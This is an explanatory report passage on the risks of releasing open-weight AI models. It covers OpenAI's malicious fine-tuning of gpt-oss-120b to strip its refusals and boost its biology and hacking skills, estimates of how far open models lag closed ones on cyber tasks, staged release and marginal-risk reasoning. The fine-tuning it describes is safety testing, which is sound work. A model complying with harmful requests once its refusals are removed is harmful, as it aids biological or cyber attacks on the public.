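A developer that can't prevent tampering can still test how dangerous a tampered version would be. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as harmful as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who has technical experts and at least $1 million for computing but could not build a similar model from scratch.

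They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards desired answers, to train the model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general abilities changed little. Next they trained it to research biology problems with a web browser and to solve hacking puzzles.

The modified model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on average in tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

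OpenAI rates a model's biological risk as "High" if the model gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below this level, and its safety advisers concluded that the modified gpt-oss-120b was too, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

OpenAI also compared the modified model with other open-weight models. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI hadn't given the other models the same malicious training, so their worst-case versions may be closer to gpt-oss than these results suggest.

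This test is much more useful than counting how often the released model refuses. But OpenAI chose the tests and the threshold for a model it wanted to release. The results also show only what OpenAI's methods could achieve in 2025, and copies of gpt-oss will still be available when attackers have better training methods and tools.

The study also raised doubts about partial filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been cut in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues may have got better results because they filtered much more thoroughly. A model trained on only half the documents on a subject can still learn most of the facts if the documents repeat one another.

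Of the ten model families from 2025 that Casper and colleagues checked for watermarks, only gpt-oss came with a report of tests like these. At least one later developer, the American company Thinking Machines, has reported similar tests. Before releasing its Inkling models in July 2026, it made fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests. It found that these versions were no more helpful for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber attacks than existing open-weight models.

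Thinking Machines' post describes training the models to comply, but not training them to get better at dangerous tasks, which OpenAI did. The post gives no scores, but four outside organisations tested Inkling before release and reached similar conclusions, which makes the result more credible. Tse and colleagues recommend malicious fine-tuning before any release of an advanced model. Their account of GLM-5.3, Z.AI's own model, mentions safety evaluations but doesn't say whether they included malicious fine-tuning.

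### How far behind are open models?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines could both point out that stronger closed models already existed. The longer those models stay ahead, the more time defenders have to prepare. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate a general gap of four to eight months between open and closed models, which had narrowed over two years.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. UK AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks where the model must carry out a long attack by itself. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

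| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The 4-to-7-month range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was further behind on the longer attack. UK AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no defenders responding to the attack, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

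Closed models improved sharply in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and UK AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match them. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

Price matters too. At the developers' advertised rates, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, so a weaker model may be good enough for someone who can afford repeated attempts and needs only one to succeed.

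### Releasing in stages, or not at all

A developer can delay releasing the weights and use the time to learn about the model. Thinking Machines describes a staged release in which a small group first uses the model through an online service, then the public does, and the developer publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it. Security researchers can use the early stages to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers have the same model.

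The developer can also let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Customers then get many of the benefits of open weights, but the developer can still monitor them and cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in recommending this stage.

Some developers have started releasing models in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to approved security partners because of concerns about misuse, then offered it more widely and through an API, and finally published the weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines previewed Inkling-Small while holding back its weights for testing. The company released the model by the end of the same month.

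A short delay before the weights are released gives defenders little time. Monitored users may not behave as they would in private, and someone planning serious misuse can wait for the weights. Staged release is probably better at revealing what a model can do and how people might misuse it carelessly than at identifying determined attackers. Developers also need to decide what evidence would make them stop the release. Thinking Machines says it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage.

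Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model is safe enough to release, even allowing for likely tampering. Developers should restrict a yellow model, for example by giving access only to approved researchers, and withhold a red one. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights. Z.AI helped write these rules and also decides how to apply them to its own models, so outside review would make its decisions easier to trust.

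*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach and criticises people who treat openness as a goal in itself. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. That could work for a small group of trusted laboratories, but the risk of a leak grows with the size of the group.

Keeping the weights private is the most reliable way to prevent tampering, as long as nobody steals them. But it protects the public only until another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, one company's decision may not delay misuse for long unless other developers also keep their weights private.

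After releasing a model, a developer can remove it from its official page. UK AI Security Institute researchers say this can slow the model's spread, and that a safer replacement may encourage people to stop using the old version. A replacement would appeal to companies that want a model that is safe and works well, but someone who values the old model because it is dangerous has no reason to switch and may still find it on other sites.

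### How much does one more release add?

Open-weight models can help criminals, but so can search engines, textbooks and closed models. The marginal-risk argument is that developers should count only the extra harm a release makes possible. Tse and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, say a release adds very little risk if the model's abilities are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

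This is a reasonable way to judge a single release. If criminals can already download a model that writes excellent scam messages, withholding another of the same quality does little to protect their victims and deprives legitimate users of a useful tool. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on this argument when they released their models.

Judging a model by how much risk it adds works less well for a series of releases. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did. Each developer could truthfully say that its model adds little, but after ten releases the attack would be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review the total increase periodically. It would also help to compare each new model with both the latest rival and a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do in 2023.

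Comparing an open-weight model with closed ones can miss some of the risk it adds. Even if it is no more capable than a closed model, it may still add risk, because the closed model's provider can monitor users and close accounts. Comparing it with other open-weight models avoids this problem, but developers rarely give rival models the same malicious fine-tuning that they give their own. A model can also add risk by being cheaper or easier to use, even if it can't do anything new.

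Supporters of open-weight models argue that they also help defenders. A hospital can use one to look for flaws in its own software without sending the code to another company. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Much of what researchers know about how easily refusals can be removed comes from studying open-weight models.

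Defenders can get some of these benefits without a public release. A developer could give approved security teams early access to a closed model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. That wouldn't help a small company that the developer overlooked, or one that can't send its data elsewhere. Even with access to a model, defenders have to test and install their repairs, while an attacker needs only one system that hasn't been updated. Open release is therefore more likely to help where defenders can act quickly.

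Tse and colleagues consider society's ability to withstand attacks when assessing whether a model is safe to release. Some of society's protections don't depend on the model. A company that makes synthetic DNA, for example, can check every order for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer used AI.
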